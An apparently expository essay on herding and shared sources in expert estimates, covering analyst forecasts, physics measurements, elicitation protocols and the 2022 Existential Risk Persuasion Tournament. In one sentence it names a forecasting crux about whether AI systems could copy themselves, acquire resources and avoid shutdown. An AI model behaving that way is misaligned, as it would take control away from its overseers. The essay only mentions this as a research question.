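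The test averages the share of forecasts above the consensus that were too high and the share of forecasts below it that were too low. This average should be one half if analysts report what they believe. A lower average indicates herding, and a higher one indicates anti-herding, which means reporting a number further from the consensus than one's own best estimate.

Averaging the two shares protects the test from unexpected events. If a recession reduces every company's earnings, forecasts above the consensus will be too high more often, but forecasts below it will be too low less often, and the two changes roughly cancel out. The result is also not distorted when analysts all read the same report, because the test compares each forecast with the outcome and does not measure how similar the forecasts are to each other.

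Bernhardt and colleagues found anti-herding. *Do German security analysts herd?* (Naujoks, Aretz and colleagues, 2009) found the same among German analysts using the same method.

Other studies found herding. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, examined forecasts of economic growth and found that forecasters moved towards the average of others' forecasts from the previous period. They warned that a group could converge on the wrong value this way, and that the spread of its forecasts would then be a poor measure of uncertainty. Jegadeesh and Kim (2010), in *Do Analysts Herd?*, studied recommendations to buy or sell shares and found that prices reacted more strongly when a new recommendation moved away from the consensus than when it moved towards it. This suggests that investors expect analysts to herd and so give their agreement less weight. *Do Financial Analysts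 Herd* measured how the spread of earnings forecasts changes with the number of analysts, and found strong evidence of an incentive to herd.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies tested for different things. An economist might move towards last month's average as an honest response to what other people know, and report the result truthfully. This would look like copying in Gallo and colleagues' study but would pass Bernhardt and colleagues' test. The recommendations that Jegadeesh and Kim studied are also limited to a few options, such as "buy", "hold" and "sell", and the cascade models predict that people copy more when they cannot report a precise number. Jegadeesh and Kim's evidence is also less direct, since an analyst who breaks with the consensus may simply have more important news. Finally, forecasters may have an incentive to herd but not do so, if their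 incentive to stand out is stronger.

Forecasts can depend on one another even when analysts anti-herd. The test checks whether analysts honestly report their all-things-considered estimates, which already include what they learned from one another. Estimize users gave too much weight to their own information, yet seeing other people's estimates still made their average forecast less accurate. Even if a similar test found no deliberate herding among experts on catastrophic risk, their agreement could come largely from a shared source.

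### Physical constants

Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, compared historical measurements and recommended values of constants such as the speed of light with more precise later ones. They found that scientists had consistently underestimated their errors, much as people in psychological experiments are overconfident in their judgements.

Measurements in physics and astronomy have also clustered. According to *A selected history of expectation bias in physics*, published values for the speed of light stayed close together for years and then jumped to a new cluster, often many error bars away. Between 1935 and 1941 they converged on a figure 17 kilometres per second below the modern one. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) reports that estimates of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy,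 similarly clustered around one widely accepted value. It also retells Richard Feynman's account of how later experimenters moved away from Robert Millikan's somewhat wrong figure for the charge of the electron only in small steps, because nobody wanted to contradict a Nobel laureate.

Scientists can produce such clusters without dishonesty. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes how physicists commonly compare a new result with the accepted theory or with other experiments. If it disagrees, they look for mistakes, usually find one, and continue until the result agrees. They stop there, although mistakes that push the result the other way may remain. Similarly, an analyst who calculates a 30% risk where colleagues say 5% may check the model repeatedly, while one who gets 5% at the first attempt publishes it.

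The jumps may instead reflect a flaw in technique that the earlier experiments shared. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) notes that several of the best-known jumps coincided with large improvements in accuracy, which suggests that physicists had switched to a new technique. If a shared flaw was the cause, nobody copied anybody, but a reader who treated the measurements as independent would have been just as wrong. Not all constants show jumps. The Particle Data Group, which compiles measurements in particle physics, found that most histories show a "dull progression" towards greater precision, a description that *Scientific progress goes zig-zag* (2016) quotes but disagrees with.

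Agreement that is too close for the stated error bars is a more direct sign of herding than jumps are. If ten laboratories each have an independent error of about 10 units, their results should typically differ by around that much, so it would be suspicious if all ten lay within two units of each other. *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* reports such a case from two particle accelerators, where measurements matched each other and the accepted theory far more closely than their error bars implied. The alternative explanation is that the physicists had overstated their errors.

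Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, made a much larger comparison, using 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. He took pairs of measurements of the same quantity and divided the difference between them by their combined uncertainty. The table gives the share of pairs that differed by more than two and more than five times that uncertainty.

| Measurements | More than 2 times | More than 5 times |
|---|---|---|
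| Expected from normally distributed errors | 4.6% | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 18% | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 16% | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 16% | 3.3% |
| Physical constants | 22% | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 35% | 12% |
| Comparisons between national standards laboratories | 23% | 6.2% |

In the comparisons between laboratories, all the laboratories measured the same thing, such as a mass standard or an archaeological sample, without knowing the expected answer or each other's results. These laboratories disagreed most. If they judged their own errors as well as particle physicists do, this would suggest that seeing earlier results draws published measurements together, and that the other rows understate how wrong scientists can be. But many were commercial laboratories in fields such as toxicology, and may have judged their errors less well. This objection applies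 much less to national standards laboratories, and their rate of extreme disagreement was still more than twice that of particle physics, though they measured different things.

### Working without seeing the answer

Physicists respond to this problem with blind analysis, which *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* defines as a measurement performed without looking at the answer. An early example is Dunnington's measurement of the electron's charge-to-mass ratio. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which he did not measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish. Until then, he could not tell whether his result was close to the accepted value, so he could not use agreement with that value as a reason to stop checking for mistakes.

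Modern experiments often add a secret number to the data instead. *Considerations in the Interpretation of Cosmological Anomalies* (2014) criticized cosmologists for not yet using blind analysis widely, although it had been standard in particle physics and medicine for decades. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) describes an elaborate version used in a galaxy survey. Each team worked from three versions of the data, altered by different hidden amounts. One alteration differed between teams, so that they could not accidentally learn the answer by comparing their data. Each team removed this alteration before starting its analysis. A second alteration, whose key was held by someone outside the analysis, stayed in place until the collaboration had agreed to reveal the results. The teams did not change the analysis afterwards.

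*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* argues that blinding makes errors harder to find and can hide unexpected events in the part of the data that nobody is allowed to look at. It concludes that these drawbacks are too great, given that the problem blinding is meant to solve may not exist.

Blind analysis hides the analyst's own result, while a blind round in an expert survey hides everyone else's. A hidden offset cannot help an expert who reports an intuitive judgement, because the expert knows the number as soon as they think of it, but it could help with a calculated risk. For example, an analyst might estimate the risk of a laboratory-caused pandemic by multiplying an accident rate, the chance that an accident infects somebody, and the chance that the infection spreads. A colleague could secretly rescale one of these inputs and reveal the change only after the analyst had settled on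 the others, so that the analyst could not adjust them to reach a familiar answer.

### How forecasting platforms hide the crowd

Metaculus hides the community prediction for a while after a question opens. It says this avoids giving too much weight to the first forecasts, which could bias later ones. Users can also choose to hide the community prediction from themselves at any time. Estimize is stricter, because every user must answer before seeing the crowd's estimates, however late they arrive. On a question that stays open for decades, most forecasters will probably join after the hidden period has ended.

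The method of combining forecasts affects how much herding matters. Metaculus uses a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. These reflect the latest news, but they also come from people who could see the crowd's median. Users can also "reaffirm" an old forecast, which records it again as current. If many people join late and enter numbers near the displayed median, it will become more stable without anyone having found new evidence.

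Metaculus's scoring does little to discourage forecasters from copying the community prediction. Someone who always copied it would score well on the site's baseline measure of accuracy, because the community prediction is usually good. They would usually also do well on the measure that compares forecasters with each other, because the community prediction is often better than any individual forecaster. Weighting forecasters by their records is not an obvious solution either. For questions that resolved in 2021, a formula that calibrated and weighted each user had an average squared error of 0.107, compared with 0.108 for the ordinary community prediction. Metaculus stopped using the formula in November 2024.

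Metaculus gives a plausible reason for its hidden period, but the Estimize experiment is stronger evidence for hiding forecasts because it compared blind and visible forecasts of the same events. Metaculus could run a similar test by randomly varying the length of the hidden period across questions that resolve soon.

### When no outcome arrives

Da and Huang needed the companies' announced earnings to show that copying had made the average estimate less accurate. The organiser of a survey on human extinction could hide other people's answers from half of the participants, as Estimize did. This would show how far people change their estimates when they see other people's, and how much closer together the estimates become. But there would be no outcomes to show which half was more accurate, or to run the test used by Bernhardt and colleagues.

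Comparing the spread of results with their error bars doesn't require knowing the right answer, so in principle it could work for catastrophic risk. An organiser could ask each expert for a range as well as a best estimate. If most experts said their estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but nearly all the estimates were within a factor of two of each other, the organiser would have reason to suspect copying or shared sources. This would be weak evidence, because honest and independent experts could also give wide ranges and similar best estimates. Some of the uncertainty, such as whether a new technology will work at all, affects every expert equally.

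Long horizons also change experts' incentives. A financial analyst who follows the crowd loses out when the crowd is wrong and a rival is right. If no outcome is due for 75 years, experts can't gain by being right, and their reputations depend entirely on how colleagues and the public react to their estimates today. That reaction may favour the consensus of the whole field or of the expert's own smaller group, so estimates could form several clusters instead of one. Contests still matter if organisers reward the experts who best predict the rest of the panel's estimates rather than the outcome.

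Mistakes about extinction risk can also last longer. The wrong values for the speed of light lasted until physicists developed better instruments, and an incorrect earnings forecast lasts a few months at most, but no instrument measures the probability of extinction. New evidence can still change experts' minds, as it does in the cascade models, but they may disagree about what it means, and those who were wrong may never find out.

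Organisers can test their procedures on questions that resolve soon, but the benefit of hiding forecasts may not carry over to questions about catastrophic risk. Hiding forecasts preserves the evidence that people hold separately. Estimize users may have had plenty of such evidence, since some could have been employees or customers of the companies they were forecasting. Experts on catastrophic risk who have all read the same few papers have less of it. Hiding their forecasts from one another might make little difference to the pooled estimate, and recruiting people who have studied different evidence could help more.

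## Structured expert elicitation for physical hazards

To decide how strong a nuclear plant or sea wall should be, engineers need to know how likely severe earthquakes or floods are. The historical record is often too short to estimate this, so they ask experts. Researchers have developed several procedures for collecting the experts' estimates, which differ in what the experts learn about each other's views and when.

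### Delphi and IDEA

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi technique in the 1950s. Panellists answer privately, read the facilitator's summary of the anonymised answers, and answer again, sometimes over several rounds. Beard and colleagues add that panellists with extreme answers must justify them.

Anonymity makes it harder to defer to a famous colleague, because nobody knows which answer came from whom. But requiring only outliers to justify their estimates gives them a reason to move towards the middle. In the earlier panel of ten, the expert who said 0.1% might switch to 1% to avoid having to justify the lower figure. That would raise the geometric mean of odds from 2.8% to 3.5% without any new evidence.

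In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), participants study the question and make a private estimate, then see the group's estimates and discuss them without aiming for consensus. Each person then makes a second private estimate, and the organiser pools these, usually with equal weights. The organiser can also compare each person's two estimates to measure how far the discussion moved them.

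Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*. They asked 76 participants in eight groups to predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled estimates almost always beat individual ones, and the second round improved both. In the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues, by contrast, people saw each other's numbers and the average became no more accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that the reef participants could also exchange arguments and discover that they had understood a question differently.

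A before-and-after comparison can't show that discussion caused the improvement, because people might also have improved with more time to think. A control group that answered twice without discussion would help settle this. Fourteen outcomes on one reef are also a small sample, and a single unusual season could affect many of them. Beard and colleagues warn that discussion sometimes pushes people towards the most extreme views in the group, particularly when they identify with opposing camps.

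### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by how well they answer calibration questions, whose answers the organiser knows or can soon find out. For each question, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The expert thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the lowest number and a 5% chance that it is above the highest.

If the expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will be below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. Kurowicka, Aspinall and Cooke (2024), in *Foundational Aspects for Incorporating Dependencies in Copula-Based Bayesian Networks*, explain how the model measures departures from this pattern. If *n* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ the actual share of true values in each interval and *p*ᵢ the expected share, the organiser calculates:

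2*n* × Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The expert's score for statistical accuracy is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. With 16 questions, an expert should expect one or two true values to fall outside their ranges. If four fall outside, two on each side, and the rest are split evenly around the expert's medians, the score is 0.40. If eight fall outside, four on each side, the score drops to 0.001.

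Experts could be well calibrated just by giving very wide ranges, so the model also includes an informativeness score, which is higher for narrower ranges. The organiser multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the result. Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. With such a cutoff, experts maximise their expected weight in the long run by reporting what they believe.

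The model doesn't specify what experts may know about each other's answers, and it doesn't correct for shared evidence.

### Why earthquake experts needed a different procedure

In the late 1980s, two groups estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear plants in the central and eastern United States: Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute, funded by the power industry. Large earthquakes are rare in this region, so both groups relied heavily on expert judgement. Livermore's mean estimates were much higher than the Institute's at many sites, but the medians were considerably closer.

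The pooling rule explains part of the difference. One of Livermore's five ground-motion experts favoured a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others expected, which greatly affected the mean. Suppose four experts put the yearly chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000, and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert contributes 96% of it. The median is still 1 in 100,000, and the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 40,000.

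The choice of experts and how the organisers questioned them also mattered. The Institute used six teams of earth scientists, while Livermore questioned experts individually. When Livermore questioned its experts again in the early 1990s and asked more carefully about their uncertainty, its mean estimates moved much closer to the Institute's. Much of the original gap therefore came from the procedures rather than from disagreement about earthquakes.

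The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reached a similar conclusion in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (1997), which found that many of the main pitfalls were procedural. Its most elaborate procedure works roughly as follows:

1. All the experts receive the same data.
2. Supporters of rival models argue for them at workshops, and the other experts question them.
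3. Each expert then stops acting as an advocate and judges how much support every model deserves.
4. The experts see and challenge each other's provisional judgements, and can revise them.
5. A facilitator combines the final judgements, normally with equal weights.

The result should represent the range of views the wider technical community would hold if all its members had seen the same data and taken part in the same discussions. An expert with an unusual model has to defend it before it can dominate the average. This protects against a careless outlier, but it may also put pressure on an expert who is the only one to be right.

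Agreement among SSHAC experts is weaker evidence than agreement among people who report independent impressions. Suppose specialists are split 70 to 30 between two models. Five experts who correctly report this split will all give the first model 70%, and the pooled figure should also be 70%. A reader who started at 50% and treated the five answers as independent evidence would multiply the odds and arrive at 98.6%.

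| Procedure | What experts know before their first answer | What they learn before their final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Nothing about the panel's answers | An anonymous summary of answers and reasons |
| IDEA | Nothing about the group's answers | The group's estimates and an open discussion |
| Cooke's model | Depends on the organiser | Depends on the organiser |
| SSHAC's most elaborate procedure | Shared data and the arguments for rival models | Each other's provisional judgements and challenges to them |

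### Ice sheets and sea level

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019), Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues used Cooke's model to estimate how much melting ice could raise sea level. They held separate two-day workshops with 13 experts in Washington and nine near London. Each expert answered 16 calibration questions about their field and estimated snow accumulation, surface run-off and ice discharge for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica, assuming either 2°C or 5°C of warming by 2100.

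The experts discussed the questions as a group before answering privately. On the second day, they saw pooled results, calculated with both equal and performance weights, and could revise their answers. Bamber and colleagues report that few did. The feedback therefore seems to have caused little herding, but the earlier discussion may have caused more. Nobody can measure the discussion's effect, because the experts recorded no estimates beforehand.

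Bamber and colleagues excluded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the definitions or baseline values. Of the remaining 20, only eight had a statistical accuracy of at least 0.01, the cutoff for receiving any weight. *Supplementary Information for Ice sheet contributions to future sea level rise*, by Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues, lists the scores and weights.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Weight |
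|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.40 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.52 | 28% |
| 8 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 12 | 0.09 | 9% |
| 27 | 0.09 | 8% |
| 9 | 0.09 | 7% |
| 24 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 6 | 0.03 | 3% |
| The other 12 | Below 0.01 | 0 |

With these weights, the median estimate was that the ice sheets would add 26 cm to sea level by 2100 with 2°C of warming and 51 cm with 5°C. The 95th percentiles were 81 cm and 178 cm. After adding other causes, such as the expansion of warming seawater, Bamber and colleagues concluded that planners should consider a total rise of more than two metres this century.

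They also calculated results with the same eight experts weighted equally. The next table compares the two methods for 5°C of warming. It excludes ice loss continuing at its 2000–2010 rate, which would add about 8 cm by 2100.

| Year | Median, equal weights | Median, performance weights | 95th percentile, equal weights | 95th percentile, performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2100 | 46 cm | 43 cm | 179 cm | 170 cm |
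| 2200 | 129 cm | 115 cm | 844 cm | 735 cm |
| 2300 | 214 cm | 202 cm | 1,070 cm | 966 cm |

The differences for 2100 are small, but the equal-weight results already exclude the 12 experts who scored worst. The briefing for the workshops also compared equal and performance weighting for an earlier panel of nine experts who had considered 3°C of warming. Giving all nine equal weight produced a median of 58 cm and a 95th percentile of 112 cm. Performance weighting kept only two of them, and the figures fell to 31 cm and 72 cm. The choice of which experts to exclude can therefore affect the results much more than the weights given to the rest.

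The two experts with the most weight in the 2019 study disagreed considerably. For 2100 and 5°C of warming, Kurowicka and colleagues report an average sea-level estimate of 79 cm for expert 3 and 43 cm for expert 14. The performance-weighted mean was 59 cm. Removing expert 3 would lower it to about 51 cm, and removing expert 14 would raise it to about 65 cm. Bamber and colleagues found that their results were robust to the loss of any one expert, but they tested how the pooled answers scored on the calibration questions, not how much the sea-level estimates changed.

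This disagreement suggests that the workshops did not force the experts into a consensus, but the experts could still have shared an error. Bamber and colleagues think the high estimates probably reflect recent research, including a hypothesis that tall ice cliffs could collapse under their own weight. If several experts raised their upper estimates because of the same few papers, performance weights would not reveal this. The American and European panels gave broadly similar results, but both had access to the same literature.

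### Tests on questions left out of the weighting

On the calibration questions, the performance-weighted combination scored 0.63 for statistical accuracy, compared with 0.13 for equal weights. But the weights came from those same questions, so this comparison favours performance weighting. A fairer test sets the weights using some of the questions and scores the combination on the others. Bamber and colleagues say that in earlier tests of this kind, performance weighting did better on both statistical accuracy and informativeness.

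Colson and Cooke found more mixed results in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment* (2017), which examined 33 studies from 2006 to 2015. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 studies. If the methods were equally good, a result that strong would occur only about one time in 1,000. But performance weighting was less statistically accurate on the remaining questions. It scored higher overall because its ranges were much narrower, which the combined score rewards. Someone designing a sea wall might reasonably prefer wider ranges that contain the truth more often.

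Robert Clemen had already questioned the method's advantage in *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), after testing it by leaving out one question at a time. Cooke objected that this test is biased against performance weighting. If an expert does badly on one question, leaving it out raises that expert's weight in the combined estimate for that same question. Leaving out more questions at a time reduces this problem, but leaves fewer for setting the weights.

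All these tests use calibration questions, which may be much easier than the questions organisers want answered. One question for the earlier ice-sheet panel was about the balance between snowfall and melting on Iceland's main ice caps in 2009–10. An expert who gives sensible ranges for recent measurements in Iceland may be less reliable about Antarctica in 2300. Beard and colleagues' informal ratings of methods for estimating existential risk reflect this difficulty. They rate weighted aggregation as no better overall than a simple survey, and harder to carry out.

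### Weak estimates of existential risk

Beard and colleagues found that researchers often repeat estimates from poor applications of these and other methods, even when better estimates exist. One widely cited probability for a supervolcanic eruption is higher than most others, and volcanologists often consider it pessimistic. Many of the sources they reviewed neither indicated uncertainty nor explained their reasoning, though doing so would have taken little extra work. Beard and colleagues think the main reason is reputation, since authors may seem less credible if they admit uncertainty and are easier to criticise if they explain their reasoning.

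Estimates can also mislead when people reuse them for a purpose their authors didn't intend. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, note that researchers sometimes choose a probability as a placeholder so other work can continue, or to draw attention to a problem. Such a number doesn't need to be very accurate. Someone who later uses it to compare the costs and benefits of a policy needs much more accuracy, but may not realise that the original author never aimed for it.

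Seth Baum built on Beard and colleagues' review in his reply, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* (2020). He observed that the methods that give the best results are generally the hardest to use, so better estimates will take more work. He also argued that decision-makers only sometimes need a probability, and that analysts should concentrate on supporting real decisions. For example, if a government would fund a cheap precaution whether the risk were 0.1% or 10%, a long elicitation to narrow that range would not help it decide.

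Baum's point about cost helps explain why there are so few elaborate studies, but it does less to excuse publishing a number without a range or an explanation. His point about decisions also suggests a way to limit copying, because researchers who don't need a probability have no reason to repeat a weak one.

Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of Delphi, IDEA and similar methods, but they oppose Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel's proposal to give a panel the results of every available method before asking for its members' overall judgements. They think this would make different approaches too alike and could introduce bias. An organiser could avoid much of this problem by collecting each member's private estimate before showing the panel the other results.

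### Safeguards when no calibration question resembles the catastrophe

Performance weights are the hardest safeguard to justify for unprecedented events. An organiser could test experts on smaller or nearer-term events, but Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success on these relates to success on long-range questions. If short-range accuracy is almost unrelated to views on long-term risk, as it was in the 2022 tournament, the weights would barely change the mean risk estimate.

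Calibration questions are also too few to test beliefs about very unlikely events. A perfectly calibrated expert would need to answer 1,000 questions to expect even one true value above their 99.9th percentiles. A shorter test can still expose an expert who is badly overconfident about ordinary quantities.

*Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) found that experts largely agreed about who among them was most expert, but that these rankings were a poor guide to performance. Weighting estimates by reputation would also give the most influence to the people whose estimates others are most likely to have copied.

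An organiser can ask the same experts the same question again much later, without showing them their original answers. Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall did this two years apart in their earlier ice-sheet study. An expert whose answers differ may have been guessing the first time. But Beard and colleagues note that the expert may also have learned something in between, and penalising that would reward people who never change their minds.

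Private first estimates are useful even if nobody learns the right answer. If the organiser publishes both the first and final estimates, readers can see whether experts agreed from the start or only after discussion. The organiser can also ask experts which published numbers they remember and whether they relied on them.

Careful definitions also help, even without calibration. During the ice-sheet study, the organisers found that four of the 22 experts had counted all the ice flowing into the sea, including ice that was already displacing water and so would not raise sea level. One of the four had a large weight, and Bamber and colleagues had to correct that expert's figures. Experts are even more likely to interpret a phrase such as "loss of control over AI" in different ways. Discussing what the question means before the first estimates is safer than discussing the answer.

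Separate panels provide another check. When European authorities assessed uncertainty in models of nuclear accidents, they required two elicitation teams to recruit different experts and use the same procedure. Bamber and colleagues report that the results were similar. Using separate teams also prevents one facilitator from influencing every expert. David Manheim found that infectious-disease experts often dismissed the idea of a natural disease that kills a billion people until he described comparable natural disasters and asked why this one was impossible. His questions probably made them think more carefully, but their later agreement may partly reflect having heard the same arguments from the same person.

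Organisers can also ask experts how the causes of a catastrophe are linked. In the ice-sheet study, experts estimated how likely one process was to be extreme if another was. Kurowicka and colleagues found that including these links raised the probability of the ice sheets adding more than two metres to sea level by 2100 from 1% to 4.8%, although the median fell slightly. An analyst who multiplies several probabilities to estimate the risk of a pandemic or nuclear war could make a similar mistake by treating the steps as independent.

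These safeguards cannot supply knowledge that the experts lack. Beard and colleagues cite a warning by Granger Morgan, who studies expert elicitation, that some highly ambiguous subjects may have no reliable experts. A careful procedure might still produce a precise median in such cases, and people could be more inclined to repeat that figure because the procedure is known for its rigour. An organiser can make this less likely by publishing every expert's range alongside the pooled estimate.

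## Surveys, tournaments and panels on existential risk

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, combined several of these safeguards. Participants made private first estimates, argued with people who disagreed with them, and then estimated again. The tournament is probably the best record of how forecasters respond to each other's estimates of extinction risk.

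### How the tournament worked

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. (Some summaries give the two group sizes the wrong way round.) They went through four stages:

1. Each person forecast alone and wrote down reasons, without seeing any other participant's forecast.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts. They saw their teammates' forecasts, discussed them and could revise their own.
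3. The organisers mixed superforecasters and experts, so that each camp saw the other's forecasts and arguments.
4. Each team read a summary of another team's reasoning, and its members could revise once more.

In the first stage, participants could not see one another's forecasts, but they could see published ones. The background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. The others were 10%, 0.05% and "0 to 10%".

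Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that participants could earn most of the prize money without predicting extinction, by making arguments that persuaded others, forecasting nearer events such as a small pandemic, or guessing what other participants would say. According to the article, the tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000.

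The final medians for the period to 2100 were far apart:

| Outcome by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% | 2.2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.4 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that the camps disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, their estimates of the risk of extinction from nuclear war differed almost as much as their estimates for AI.

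Such gaps can grow when later research builds on the estimates. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculated how much future technology might add to a person's yearly risk of death. It used the tournament's median estimates for engineered pandemics, taken after each camp had seen the other's estimates. The superforecasters' answers implied an extra 0.0021% and the experts' an extra 0.0385%, about 18 times as much. The experts' figure came from only 14 biosecurity specialists.

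### Three explanations for the lack of agreement

Few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. They may have resisted herding, or they may have herded within each of the two camps, so that discussion brought each camp's estimates closer together without shifting the camp as a whole. Another possible explanation is that many people stopped paying attention.

If the two camps had deferred to each other, their estimates should have converged in the third stage. An expert at 3% and a superforecaster at 0.38% would both have ended at about 1.1% if each had moved halfway towards the other in log odds. Karger and colleagues say the failure to converge would be puzzling if participants had been weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking for evidence that confirmed their views, knowing that no outcome was likely to embarrass them.

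Karger and colleagues report that people who were strongly worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. These people also overestimated how worried everyone else was. People who misjudge the group's opinion can hardly be copying it accurately, but they may be following a smaller circle that they think is typical.

The lack of movement is therefore good evidence that the camps did not herd towards each other during those months. It is much weaker evidence that the estimates were independent, because experts might have adopted their colleagues' estimates beforehand.

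Herding inside each camp is harder to rule out, because a camp's median can stay the same while its forecasts converge. Suppose five experts begin at 0.5%, 1%, 3%, 10% and 30%, and after discussion move to 2%, 2.5%, 3%, 4% and 6%. The median is 3% both times, but the highest estimate falls from 60 times the lowest to three times the lowest. An analyst could detect this convergence by comparing the spread of each camp's forecasts at the end of the first and second stages.

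Some participants noticed copying. One recalled people deferring to published estimates or group averages, and thought about an eighth of the group had reused a calculation by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with their own numbers. Another, who put the risk of AI extinction at 22%, suspected people had treated Carlsmith's figure and the 10% estimate of Toby Ord, another philosopher, as the alarmist end of the range and had not wanted to go above it. These are impressions from people who each saw only part of the tournament. The superforecasters had the same list of earlier estimates and still ended at 0.38%, so the list cannot have moved everyone to 5%.

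Recruitment may have produced two clusters before discussion began. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which existential risk is a major concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People in the same movement tend to know each other and read the same authors. Forecasting experience does not by itself lead to low estimates. According to Astral Codex Ten, Metaculus users put the chance of a similar global catastrophe at 30% in the summer of 2022, when the tournament's superforecasters gave 9%. The article suggests that Metaculus is especially popular with people who already worry about existential risk.

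People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Specialist evidence would not normally produce this pattern, since someone who studies how AI models are trained learns little about missile silos. A common cause seems more likely, such as a general view of how well governments cope with danger, or a habit of using larger or smaller numbers. People could pick up such an outlook from friends or arrive at it alone, so the correlation doesn't establish herding. It does mean that one person's alarm about three hazards doesn't amount to three separate warnings.

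### Tired participants

Participants' accounts make low engagement sound plausible. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers spread persuasion over too many questions, 59 in all. They asked participants to concentrate on at least 15 and encouraged them to comment on more. McCluskey would have preferred to debate a few central points, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He got one sceptic to reconsider by pointing to published work on how a machine could reason about causes, but he suspected the sceptic had other objections that never came up.

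Several other participants said that momentum faded. By the time superforecasters and experts met, they had been working for months, and the rules no longer required them to post in the forum. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, often waited more than a week for a reply, and by then had forgotten the details. Most teammates were identified only by anonymous usernames.

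A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement says that 19% of superforecasters and 51% of experts dropped out. Losing that many experts makes any change in their median harder to interpret. If the least worried experts had left, the median would have risen without anyone changing their mind, which could have offset a real shift towards the superforecasters' estimates.

Fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because the most active participants hardly changed their forecasts either. The camps also disagreed about more than when advanced AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, which was still six times as high. The starting figures differ from the earlier ones because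 fewer people answered this survey.

### A second attempt with 22 people

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes two groups of participants, 22 people in all. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The "skeptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

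Neither group moved much towards the other. The participants did identify cruxes, questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about the longer-term risk. One of the best cruxes was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Based on their forecasts, the participants could expect the answer to close about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

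The two groups were much closer on a broader question, whether AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. The sceptics gave this a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Part of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI might cause harm and how severe that harm might be.

This exercise is strong evidence against the idea that the camps would have converged in the tournament if they had concentrated. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) presents it as a study of the limits of adversarial collaboration. But the organisers chose people who already disagreed sharply, and such people may be unusually hard to persuade. The result is weak evidence of how a junior researcher with no firm opinion would react to a room full of colleagues who all say 20%.

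### Rewarding people for predicting each other

The tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions with answers due after 2030. Each participant gave a personal forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would forecast. Participants scored higher when these predictions were closer to the actual forecasts.

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some forecasters to reciprocal scoring and rewarded others for accuracy. The two groups were equally accurate, and both beat a control group.

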